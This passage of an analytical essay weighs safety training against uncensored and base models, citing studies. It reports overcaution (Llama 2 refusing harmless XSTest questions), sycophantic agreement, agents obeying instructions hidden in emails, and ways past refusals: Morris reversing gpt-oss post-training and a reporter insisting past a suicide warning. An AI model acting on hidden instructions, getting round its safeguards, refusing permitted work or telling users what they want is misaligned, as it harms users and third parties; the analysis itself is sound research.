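Ball and Hackemann's own argument is more general. They call current alignment methods a "censor's toolkit" because the methods make a model do what somebody intends, whoever that is and whether or not the intention is good. A censor can therefore use any improvement made for safety.

They find the same double use at every stage of development. A developer can filter facts out of the pretraining data, which is expensive but has the deepest effect because the model never learns them. Post-training costs less and its effects last, although further training can reverse them. Changing the system prompt or adding an output filter costs almost nothing and leaves the model's knowledge intact. Musk apparently changed Grok in this last way. He had publicly promised to fix answers he disliked, and Grok praised Hitler after a round of changes that included an instruction to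 be more "politically incorrect".

Other evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to China. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) compared two versions of Grok and found the newer one significantly more conservative. Timoneda also cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English.

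Since all alignment changes what a model says, Ball and Hackemann need a test for misuse. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. The human rights test works reasonably well. Hiding a massacre clearly violates such a right, and it would be odd to say the same of withholding a nerve gas recipe. The second test seems too broad, because a company's ordinary commercial decisions about its chatbot could count as misuse.

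They ask for outside audits, better measurements of censorship and enough competition that users have a choice, not for an end to alignment research. They also note the counterargument that governments can censor in other ways, such as by banning foreign models. Chinese developers also probably didn't need Western safety researchers to come up with something as simple as a list of forbidden prompts. The argument is stronger against research that aims to make refusals impossible to remove. If that research succeeded, Beijing could use it too, and nobody could remove the censorship from a Chinese model as was done to make R1 1776.

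### Whether a model can be neutral

A model with nobody's values might seem to solve the problem of training in one community's values. Timoneda's experiment shows how differently developers handle a contested issue. In 7,500 conversations, scripted users revealed their politics in small talk and then asked six AI systems about one of five topics. On abortion, GPT agreed with whoever was asking, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Grok accommodated only conservatives.

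The objectors don't want a model that refuses everyone, as Gemma did, or one that tells each person what they already believed, as GPT did, though both could be described as treating users equally. Giving both sides, as Tam's post-trained Llama did, is probably the best option for abortion, but it would be misleading on whether the climate is warming, so someone has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides. Ceron and colleagues conclude that real neutrality is impossible, since giving every opinion an equal chance would mean including defenses of Nazism.

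This seems right, but it doesn't make all models equally slanted. Developers can make their models more or less consistent across users. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems Timoneda tested took the same position regardless of who was asking. Developers can also publish their training data so that outsiders can check where a slant comes from.

### Which refusals the argument reaches

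The argument about values applies most clearly to refusals on history, politics and religion, where the model withholds facts or declines to discuss an opinion that many people hold. It also applies to refusals based on taboos that differ between cultures, such as those on sex in fiction. These refusals come from the developer's values, and another community could reasonably choose differently.

The argument over whose values are trained in hardly applies to a refusal to help make a nerve agent. That refusal does rest on a value judgment, because the developer has put other people's safety above the user's curiosity. But that judgment isn't partisan or peculiarly American, and a Republican model and a Democratic model would presumably both refuse. The same is true of refusals to produce sexual material involving children or to help defraud a particular person. Anyone who wants these refusals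 removed needs a different argument, such as the one from ownership.

Some requests fall in between because they involve acts that are legal in one country and a crime in another, such as growing cannabis, assembling a firearm at home, obtaining abortion pills or mocking a prophet. A developer that publishes one model for the whole world can't follow every country's laws at once. Ball and Hackemann warn that companies may apply the strictest rules to everyone to avoid the cost of making regional versions. Composable alignment is most useful for these requests, at least where the consequences stay mostly within the community that chose the rule. That is more plausible for cannabis than for homemade guns, which people can carry across a border.

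## The case for publishing base models unmodified

Hartford's plan for composable alignment starts with an assistant whose refusals have been removed. Other objectors want to start one stage earlier, with the unmodified base model. Removing refusals does little for them, because they either dislike the assistant itself or need to study a model that has not been trained to be one.

### What people want a base model for

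A base model helps researchers find out where a behaviour comes from. When an assistant repeats a stereotype, it may have learned it from web pages during pretraining or from example answers during post-training, and researchers can't tell which from the finished model alone. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests how well models know statistics about real populations, compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions. In every family the instruction-tuned model did at least as well, though all the models did badly. The researchers could not compare the two versions of Phi-4 because Microsoft had not released the base model "due to safety concerns".

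Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can also measure what post-training adds or takes away. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4 percent of a set of school maths problems, and the instruction-tuned version solved 91.5 percent. These scores count a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right, which favours models whose answers vary, so they don't prove that the base model would make the better maths tutor. Post-training mattered much more for small models. On a harder set of problems, it raised the score of a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters from 29.0 to 67.2 percent. Nobody outside Meta could have made these comparisons if Meta hadn't released the base models.

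Some people want a base model so they can build a different assistant. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes an attempt to influence what a model believes before it becomes an assistant. The researchers trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B Base on synthetic documents about animal welfare, mixed with ordinary web text, and gave a control copy the same amount of training on web text alone. They then trained both copies on the same 200,000 instruction examples, so any difference between the two assistants should come from the documents. If they had started from Alibaba's finished assistant, its existing training could have affected the result. A developer planning an entire post-training process raised the same concern with Qwen, Alibaba's model team, writing that any earlier assistant training "would confound" the work.

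Writers' reasons for wanting base models go back to NovelAI and the first open models. An assistant has a recognisable voice, and post-training also tends to make a model's writing less varied. One user who asked Qwen for a missing base model gave fine-tuning on novels as a reason.

### The base model as a portrait of humanity

Another argument for base models is political. In an online debate in July 2026, the user txrx0000 argued that a model with no deliberate alignment already matches the average person in the developed world, because people wrote the text it learned from. The user argued that training a model towards a company's goals moves it away from humanity, and that developers should "just release the base model" to everyone, without guardrails.

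Another user replied that text from the internet is a poor sample of humanity, since it over-represents people who write a lot and pages that are easy to collect. A third, stratos123, objected that pretraining rewards a model for imitating every kind of author and working out from the context which kind wrote the text, so a base model can write like a decent person or like Hitler. A model that imitated only the average person would predict most documents badly. txrx0000 accepted this description but answered that the model would imitate average people most accurately, because it had seen the most examples of them.

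stratos123 has the better of this exchange. A model that follows whichever voice the prompt suggests, as the base version of Llama did in Tam's tests, has no settled outlook that could represent humanity's. A novelist may want exactly that range of voices, but it is no reason to expect a base model to treat the public well.

### Why Meta left toxic text in Llama 2

In 2023, Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data for more practical reasons. It excluded some websites that held a lot of personal information but did not otherwise filter the text. A classifier rated about 0.2 percent of the English documents as probably toxic, which is still a lot of text in a collection of trillions of tokens.

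Meta wanted the model to be useful for many tasks, including detecting hate speech, which is easier for a model trained on examples of it. It also worried that heavy filtering would accidentally remove some groups of people from the data, since a filter can delete pages that mention a minority because insults often mention it too. Meta also observed that models pretrained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples in safety training.

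Later experiments support this last reason, at least on a small scale. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the base model more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove with less damage to the model's other abilities. The experiments concerned offensive language, so they provide little evidence about dangerous technical knowledge.

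This argument supports including toxic text in pretraining, but it only partly supports publishing the resulting base model. The benefit that Li and colleagues found appears after someone has treated the model to reduce its toxicity, while a person who downloads the base version gets the extra toxicity. Meta still published Llama 2's base models, but told developers to deploy them only after significant safety tuning.

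### OpenAI's gpt-oss and Jack Morris's version

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It published only the post-trained versions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could fine-tune an open model to get past its refusals. But OpenAI had fine-tuned the larger model for harmful uses and concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. If that is right, the base model would probably not have been very dangerous either, so fear of catastrophe seems a weak reason for withholding it.

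Lambert, the OLMo researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *gpt-oss* that OpenAI's decision to withhold the base models was unsurprising to anyone who followed the field, but that it "matters substantially for researchers". He thought the two models would not have been ideal for research anyway, because researchers mostly prefer base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters that use all their parameters for every token. The gpt-oss models use only a fraction of theirs for each token.

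Less than two weeks after the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, published a model he called gpt-oss-20b-base. According to VentureBeat (2025), he said he had "basically reversed the alignment part" of the training, so that the model produced natural-looking text again.

When questioned, Morris said he had recovered the original base model's "*distribution* with some error", meaning its next-token probabilities, and was not claiming to have recovered its weights. Two models with different weights can have nearly the same distribution, so the claim makes sense even though the original weights remained private.

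The new model wrote free text and no longer reasoned step by step before answering. It produced things that OpenAI's version would refuse, such as lists of profanity and plans for illegal activities. Morris also tested it on six book excerpts, and it reproduced three word for word. However, if a prompt looked like a conversation between a human and an assistant, the model sometimes still answered as a polite chatbot. In OpenAI's original chat format, it could also reason through problems, though less well.

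These traces were central to the critics' case that Morris had fine-tuned a finished model and given it the wrong name. They argued that the model no longer treated every text as a conversation but retained everything it had learned about how the assistant behaves, and that any text resembling a chat would tend to bring that behaviour back.

The critics were right about the name, because Morris's model had been through OpenAI's post-training. It is harder to say whether he recovered the distribution, because only OpenAI had the original base model needed to measure the error. Morris planned to try the same thing on Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba has published the real base versions of some of these, so comparing them with his reconstructions could show how close the method gets to the original.

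How much the error matters depends on the purpose. A novelist who likes the reconstruction's prose doesn't need the original, but a researcher measuring what OpenAI's post-training changed can't rely on the reconstruction, because any difference between it and the released model would also include the effects of Morris's own training.

### Arcee's TrueBase

In January 2026, Arcee AI, a San Francisco company with about 30 employees, went further than most developers by publishing three checkpoints from the training of Trinity Large, a model with about 400 billion parameters. The whole effort produced four models in six months and cost $20 million, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*.

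- **TrueBase** is a copy from partway through pretraining, after 10 trillion tokens and before the model had seen any instruction data.
- **Base** is the model at the end of pretraining, after 17 trillion tokens.
- **Preview** is a chat model with light post-training.

Arcee AI saved TrueBase before learning-rate annealing, the stage towards the end of pretraining when developers usually make each adjustment to the parameters smaller so that the model settles. Developers often switch to more carefully chosen text at this stage, and this is typically when they add instruction data. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* explains that most base releases include instruction data, annealing or early alignment, and that leaving these out lets researchers study what a model learns from pretraining data alone. VentureBeat suggested that companies in heavily regulated industries could also audit the model and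 align it to their own rules.

TrueBase is a poor choice for most other people. Arcee AI warns that it has no alignment for safety, helpfulness or conversational tone, and that fine-tuning it takes substantial computing power and expertise. TrueBase scored 51.6 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 75.2 percent for Preview. Arcee AI recommends Preview even for fiction, and says it excels at storytelling and role-play.

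The three checkpoints are also less useful for measurement than they look. Between TrueBase and Base, the model was trained on another 7 trillion tokens, went through annealing and was exposed to instruction data, so a researcher can't tell which of these caused a given change. ByteDance had already offered a cleaner comparison in August 2025. Its *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025) describes two base versions of one 36-billion-parameter model, one with synthetic instruction data in its pretraining and one without. ByteDance published both because such data might affect research on post-training. The instruction data improved most benchmark scores, and the version trained with it is the one named simply "Base".

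### Which developers publish base models

Neither a model's size nor its developer's nationality explains whether the base version is published. According to its model card, DeepSeek offers base versions of both V4 models it announced in April 2026, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Microsoft has withheld the base versions of much smaller models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* says the release includes both pre-trained and instruction-tuned variants. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) lists one base model, from July 2025, and three finished ones.

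| Developer | Models | Base version published? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (August 2025) | No |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (2025) | For some sizes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 (2026) | For some sizes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Yes |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS (August 2025) | Yes, with and without instruction data |
| Arcee AI | Trinity Large (January 2026) | Yes, plus TrueBase |
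| DeepSeek | V4 (April 2026) | Yes, for both sizes |
| Google | Gemma 4 (2026) | Yes |

Microsoft gave the most direct reason for withholding a base model. When mrfakename asked for the base version of Phi-4 in *Base model*, a Hugging Face discussion, a Microsoft employee replied that safety guidelines made this difficult: "Since it is not post trained, it can say unwanted things." The employee added that Microsoft was trying. When mrfakename asked about Phi-4-mini in a second thread, *base model*, Microsoft answered that it had no plan to release a base version. Base models do produce toxic text, but Google and DeepSeek evidently judged that risk acceptable.

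Alibaba's choices are more puzzling. It published base versions of several Qwen3 models but not of the 32-billion and 235-billion-parameter models, which a general objection to base models can't explain. Alibaba may have wanted to stop competitors from building on its strongest models, though this is a guess. Users asked for the missing versions for months, and one asked for the release date three times in capital letters in the title of a Hugging Face thread. According to a post that a user quoted to Qwen, one group gave up waiting and trained the finished 32-billion-parameter model further, to get back something like a base model without the assistant's style. Another user asked how that differed from training a model from scratch.

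The lack of base models also affected rival developers. *Kimi K2 Base* compares Moonshot AI's base model with an older, smaller Qwen model because the base version of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model was not available.

### Instruction data in base models

A published base model may already have been trained to answer requests. The boundary between pretraining and post-training has blurred, and developers now often add a phase between them called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that this phase has no standard definition. Midtraining is shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, and it mixes general text with specialised material such as code, maths and, often, instructions with answers. A developer can still call the result a base model because formal post-training hasn't begun.

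Arcee says that most base releases contain instruction data. That claim helps to advertise TrueBase, but other developers' accounts support it. ByteDance put such data in its standard base model. Alibaba's report on Qwen2 says that the pretraining data included "high-quality multi-task instruction data". On the page for a base version of Qwen3.5, Qwen calls the model "pre-trained only" but says that it trained the special markers that separate chat turns. This makes later fine-tuning more efficient, and it also means that the model's training included the chat format.

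If a base model was pretrained on maths questions with worked answers, a small gap between its maths scores and those of the finished model may mean only that some of the training happened earlier. This complicates the research that base models are supposed to make possible, because the high maths scores of large base models are hard to interpret without knowing what was in their pretraining data.

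Machine-written training data blurs the boundary further. One user told mrfakename that Phi-4 had no real base model because so much of its training data was synthetic. TrueBase has some of the same problem. Arcee's partner generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the 17-trillion-token dataset, so if Arcee used all of it, at least 1 trillion of TrueBase's 10 trillion training tokens were synthetic. VentureBeat reports that the aim was to rewrite web pages more concisely rather than to make the model imitate another model's answers. This may matter little to a researcher who studies instruction-following, but it matters more to a novelist because concise rewriting could remove the quirks of human prose. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a relatively "clean" example for this reason.

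### Base models that refuse

Some base models also refuse requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models built from them. The base models refused 48 percent on average and the chat models 90 percent. Both groups refused 3 percent of harmless requests. The researchers identified refusals by stock opening phrases such as "I cannot", so they may have missed some.

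Instruction data and copies of ChatGPT's answers on the web could explain part of this, but probably not all of it. The original LLaMA, one of the three models, refused about half of the harmful requests even though its web data predates ChatGPT. In a later check, Pythia, an open model trained on a well-documented collection of text, refused 13 percent. It refused all of them when the prompt began with a description of a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were claims that it did not understand or could not help.

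The exact rates therefore mean little. Kissane and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can considerably alter a base model's output, and they tested only three models. All their prompts were framed as conversations with an assistant, which a base model may well continue with a refusal. The same model might continue a story or a forum post quite differently. Downloading a base model doesn't guarantee getting one that never refuses, and developers can't rely on its refusals to protect anyone.

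A request for an "unmodified" base model is now too vague to be very useful. Researchers who study post-training need a model trained without instruction data, such as the second of ByteDance's two versions, while novelists may care more about how much of the training text came from people. Both groups would benefit if model developers said what went into pretraining and when, which is what the developer with the custom post-training plan asked Alibaba.

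## The case for safety training as the default

Safety training does little to stop a determined user, because anyone who can run an open model can also alter it or download an uncensored copy. Its defenders are mostly concerned with everyone else who downloads a popular model or opens an app that runs on one. These users get the behaviour the developer trained into the model and usually have no reason to look for another version. Without safety training, a lonely teenager gets the same unguarded model as a security researcher, though only the researcher may have wanted it. When the developer does include safety training, people who object have to find or make a different version. Defenders think the objectors can bear that burden more easily, because they know what they want and tend to be good with computers.

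The argument assumes that most people keep the default, but nobody seems to have measured how many do so with open models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or under 2 percent. But they averaged 15,461 downloads each, about 179 million in total. One person or program can download a model many times, but the number is still too large to dismiss. The assumption probably holds better for people who use somebody else's app than for hobbyists who pick their own models.

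App makers can also change the default for their users. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 1,643 applications on GitHub that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. A person who installs one of these may never learn that its maker chose an uncensored model for them.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

The usual evidence for the default compares a base model with its post-trained version. *Llama 2* (2023) reports Meta's early results on ToxiGen, a test of hateful and toxic output, and TruthfulQA, which counts answers that are both true and informative. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu gave seven models toxic and harmless prompts and scored the continuations with Google's toxicity classifier.

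| Model | Measure | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Toxic output (ToxiGen) | 24.60% | 0.01% |
| Llama 2 70B | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 50.18% | 64.14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Toxicity, harmless prompts | 20.33% | 2.58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Toxicity, toxic prompts | 98.75% | 62.79% |
| Mistral 7B | Toxicity, harmless prompts | 21.67% | 4.67% |
| Mistral 7B | Toxicity, toxic prompts | 99.50% | 79.26% |

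Zhang and colleagues describe their percentages as average scores, but some are higher than the maximum scores they report, so the percentages are more likely the share of prompts that led to toxic text. Either way, the base models often produced toxic text even when the prompt was harmless.

Safety training can't explain the whole improvement. Mistral's developer trained the model only to follow instructions, yet the model's toxicity on harmless prompts fell almost as much as Llama's. Much of that drop probably comes from learning to answer like an assistant instead of continuing text from the web. On toxic prompts, Llama's toxicity fell by 36 points and Mistral's by 20, and safety training may explain some of the difference.

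In a better test of safety training itself, Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 on the same roughly 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour, adding between none and all of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the models handled risky prompts much better, and their average helpfulness score stayed the same. Meta's own reward models scored the responses, so the scores may not reflect faults that users would notice.

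Post-trained models can still be toxic. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) stress-tested four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with ToxiGen prompts, and between 33.7 and 39.5 percent of the responses were toxic. Meta's near-zero result for Llama 2 therefore probably depends partly on how Meta ran the test.

Not every base model readily produces dangerous material. The base models that Kissane and colleagues tested refused about half of harmful requests, and in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) an ordinary base model gave harmful completions to only 9.89 percent of the test prompts. Developers can also do some of the safety work during pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues filtered and rewrote harmful web text and added examples of refusals, after which attempts to get harmful output succeeded 8.4 percent of the time, down from 38.8 percent. A base model's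 behaviour depends heavily on its data and on the prompt, which is a good reason not to give one to the public as an assistant.

### How much developers' choices matter

Current open models differ widely in their defaults. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained its first open-weight model. Reflection trained one copy of the base model for ability and another for safety and general alignment, then taught a final model to imitate both. Safety examples made up 1.6 percent of the safety copy's initial fine-tuning data and included harmless requests that look harmful.

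Reflection then tested Beam and 12 other open models on conversations that people had written for the test. Testers trying to get around refusals wrote about half of them. Reflection counted a response to a harmful request as safe if the model refused or "pivoted", meaning that it declined but gave real help with something else, such as preventing the harm. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each of four models refused or pivoted on.

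| Subject of the request | Beam | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 86.9% | 72.3% | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| Non-sexual harm to children | 87.5% | 83.6% | 43.0% | 72.8% |
| Fraud | 92.4% | 84.9% | 51.1% | 77.7% |
| Controlling or trapping another person | 90.6% | 81.7% | 57.8% | 75.0% |

Reflection designed both the test and Beam, the model that did best on it. It also counted any answer to a harmful request as a failure, even if the answer left out the dangerous details. But favouritism towards Beam can't explain the gap between the two DeepSeek models, and that gap shows how much a default can change from one release to the next.

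### Users in crisis

Hunter, of the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), says that altered models can encourage a user's plan to build a bomb. If that is right, a refusal is useful even when the instructions are easy to find elsewhere, because it interrupts the conversation.

The encouragement may come partly from post-training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models and checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. When a user objected to an answer without giving a reason, base models mostly kept it, while every post-trained model dropped correct answers more often than its base. Removing only the refusals could therefore leave an assistant that refuses nothing but still tends to agree with its user. This is a guess, since agreeing with a user about a quiz answer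 is very different from agreeing with one about a bomb. The finding also counts partly against defenders of safety training, because developers' own training made the models more agreeable.

Safety-trained models often handle suicidal users badly. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 never directly answered the six riskiest of 30 questions about suicide. But when the testers added context to prompts about suicide and self-harm, DeepSeek V3 gave harmful responses 29.6 percent of the time and Kimi K2 58.1 percent. The figures for eating disorders were 80.0 and 90.7 percent. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) compared five models and singled out Meta's Llama 4 Scout for inappropriate replies about self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

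Caution can also do harm. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd and Vaz (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees assess the open model OLMo-2-32b. As users gave more signs of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice.

*Risk and Refusal* (2026) found that removing refusals was not enough to make models respond safely to posts about suicide and self-harm. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues gave eight models such posts from social media. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused or deflected most often, on 21 to 28 percent of the posts. When the researchers suppressed refusals in two models, the models engaged more, but their responses did not reliably become safer and sometimes became riskier. A protocol written with clinicians, which told the models how to respond,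 reduced both refusals and risk. Another language model judged the responses, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, suicidal users seem to need a model with better training or instructions, which removing refusals does not provide.

### People who never chose the model

The ownership argument barely covers people who are harmed by somebody else's model. The recipient of a scam email, for example, didn't choose the model that wrote it and can't change its settings. To show the effect of safety training, Meta asked an early version of Llama 2's assistant for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars. It wrote a plea from a robbed traveller, with blanks for the names and places. A later version, with safety training, refused.

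Safety training by default mainly affects people who act on impulse or won't go to much trouble, since a professional fraudster would use another model or write a scam email himself. A man who wants to track his former girlfriend's phone might give up after a refusal, or he might search the web. The benefit to third parties depends heavily on how often each happens, which nobody knows.

Safety training can also protect the user from other people. When a model working as an agent reads email and web pages for the user, an attacker can hide instructions in them, such as an order to forward a security code. In one set of Reflection's tests, gpt-oss-120b followed the attacker's instruction 32.5 percent of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. Even someone who wants a computer to do exactly what its owner says should want the model to resist such instructions.

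### Mistral's 2023 release

In September 2023, the French start-up Mistral AI released a small model, Mistral 7B, in base and instruction-tuned versions with very few safeguards. It distributed the model through a file-sharing network, from which nobody could withdraw it. The safety researcher Paul Röttger soon published 178 questions with the model's answers. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the model discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing and explained how to kill one's wife.

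Röttger's main complaint was that Mistral AI hadn't mentioned safety at all. He said that if the company meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have been explicit about that from the start. The company's announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), says that the instruction-tuned version has no "moderation mechanism", but 404 Media reports that the company added this statement only after Röttger's posts.

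Arthur Mensch, one of the founders, defended the release in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), saying "It was not a mistake." He compared a model to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware. He argued that whoever makes the application is responsible for distributing it safely, and that the company that makes the model should give them the tools to do so.

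Mistral AI did offer one such tool, a short system prompt telling the model to avoid harmful content. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) report in *Mistral 7B* that with this prompt the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in their test, while its score on a general test of conversation fell from 6.84 to 6.58 out of 10. The system prompt therefore made the model much safer with little loss in conversation quality, but users had to know about it and add it. Mensch and his critics disagreed mostly about how the model should behave without it.

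Leaving out safety training didn't produce a consistently permissive model. When 404 Media asked how to beat one's wife, the model refused and suggested a therapist, but it gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street. This inconsistency is hard to defend on anyone's principles, since nobody chose which requests the model would refuse.

Mensch was right that application makers can do things a model's developer can't. They know whether they are building a homework helper or a tool for crime novelists and can write instructions to match. Goel and colleagues' clinical protocol worked this way, as did a short policy that Reflection put in its agent software, telling models to ignore instructions hidden in emails and files. On one test, Reflection's policy cut the success rate of attacks on a model called Inkling 1T from 43.4 to 1.1 percent.

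But some application makers add no safeguards, and a person who runs a model at home may have no application maker to rely on. That person also lacks hosted safeguards, such as the risk-control system that DeepSeek puts around its official service, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model's developer and the application maker should probably share responsibility. The developer can set a reasonable default for people who have no one else to set one, and the application maker can adjust it.

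### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that classifies text as acceptable or harmful. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software checks the user's message before the main model receives it and checks the answer before the user sees it.

Many guard models are free to download. The ones listed in *TRACE* (2026) have between 0.5 and 20 billion parameters, so the smallest can run on an ordinary home computer. Some let users set their own rules. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default policy, so whoever runs it has to write one. This fits Hartford's idea that each community should choose its own alignment, though the model gives no protection to someone who doesn't write a policy.

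Guard models vary widely in quality. In *RealGuard* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught about 64 percent of harmful requests and 53 percent of harmful responses, while Roblox Guard caught 84 and 86 percent. Larger models aren't always better. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 on harmful requests for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and 70.0 for Google's ShieldGemma, which has 27 billion. A guard gets a high F1 score only if it catches most of the harmful requests and raises few false alarms. Judging responses was harder than judging requests on all three tests that covered both.

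About a year after Mensch said that developers should supply such tools, Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) announced a similar classifier and called guardrails around the model "critical". But the classifier was an online service, so someone who had chosen a local model for privacy would have to send their conversations to Mistral AI to use it.

A guard model is useful to someone running a model alone mainly when they want one. A parent could put one on a family computer, and a hobbyist could add one to a chatbot made for friends. But it does nothing for people who have never heard of guard models, and a user who means to harm others can leave it off. A guard also can't improve an answer. If it blocks a bad reply to a suicidal user, the software still has to replace that reply, and a stock message with a helpline number may leave the user feeling dismissed.

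Guard models are therefore a good substitute for safety training in a well-run service, but a poor one on a private laptop. They would be a better substitute on laptops if the programs people use to run local models included a guard that was on by default.

### The objectors' replies

Some objectors would accept a safety-trained default if the developer also published the base model. Defenders of the default can usually agree to this, because most people who want a chatbot won't choose the base model, and those who choose it by mistake will soon notice that it doesn't work like a chatbot. The exception is a model so dangerous that even a few skilled users could cause a disaster with it. The developer of such a model would also have to ask whether to publish the safety-trained version.

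Another reply is that adults can choose for themselves. Defenders can accept this when the choice puts nobody else at risk, as with explicit fiction, crude jokes or frank answers about recreational drugs. A developer could offer these through a setting or a clearly labelled second version, which would also answer part of Röttger's complaint. But the user has to make the choice, and someone whose app came with an uncensored model hasn't made one. An adult also can't consent to fraud on the victim's behalf. Children are a harder case because a model running on a laptop can't reliably verify its user's age.

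Objectors also say that a warning may work as well as a refusal. It often does when the reader is the one at risk, since a warning about mixing two drugs may be what that person needs. It doesn't protect anyone else, because a scammer can ignore the warning and the victim never sees it. A warning also seems too weak for someone in crisis, since 404 Media's reporter got past the Dolphin model's warning about suicide just by insisting. Testers Meta hired to look for faults in early versions of Llama 2 found that the model also called a subject inappropriate and then explained it anyway, which Meta treated as a fault to fix.

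Defenders of safety training can support alternatives to blunt refusals. Meta's guidelines for Llama 2 told annotators to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks and give further information if possible. Reflection's pivot is a similar compromise for harmful requests. In its tests, Reflection counted a pivot as a failure when the request was harmless. That seems right, because a nurse with a good reason to ask about a lethal dose needs the answer, not help with something else.

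## What safety training costs users

Critics of safety training say it makes models refuse legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose, and makes their writing bland and repetitive. Both problems are real, but over-refusal seems to have become much less common since 2023, and most of the blandness probably comes from other parts of post-training.

### The blocked-uses argument

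Hartford's second reason for making uncensored models was that safety training interferes with "valid use cases." His examples were novelists whose characters rape, torture and murder, people who enjoy erotic role-play, and people who are curious about how to build a bomb but don't plan to build one.

Models refuse these requests for different reasons. Most developers would presumably let a model help with a crime novel, so a refusal there is a mistake that better training could fix. Refusing erotica is often a deliberate policy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts graphic sexual description as harmful because it is "inappropriate for a general-purpose assistant". Beam refused or redirected 96.0 percent of the harmful requests in its sexual category, compared with 87.8 percent of those about radiological and nuclear weapons. (The sexual category also covers real people who haven't consented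 and characters of unclear age, so it contains more than ordinary erotica.)

Safety training is meant to make a model refuse to explain bomb-making, since the model can't verify that the person asking is merely curious. A better-trained model could satisfy the novelist, but the other two users need a model with a different policy.

### Tests of over-refusal

Röttger, who criticised Mistral's unguarded release in 2023, also led the development of the first test dedicated to over-refusal, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It contains 250 harmless questions that share words with dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also includes 200 harmful prompts, such as one about killing a person, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The researchers read every response and marked it as a full refusal, a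 partial refusal or full compliance. A partial refusal might warn that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time.

With Meta's original system prompt, the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38 percent of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6 percent. It treated a question about buying a can of coke as a request for illegal drugs. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14 percent and partial refusals to 15.6 percent. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were reacting to particular words instead of the meaning of the questions. Meta removed the prompt after this and other criticism.

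Mistral 7B refused almost none of the harmless questions, but it also answered some of the most dangerous questions. When the researchers added Mistral's guardrail prompt, the model fully or partially refused 18.8 percent of the harmless questions. Mistral AI's test had shown only a small drop in conversation quality with such a prompt, so a general quality score can fail to reflect these refusals.

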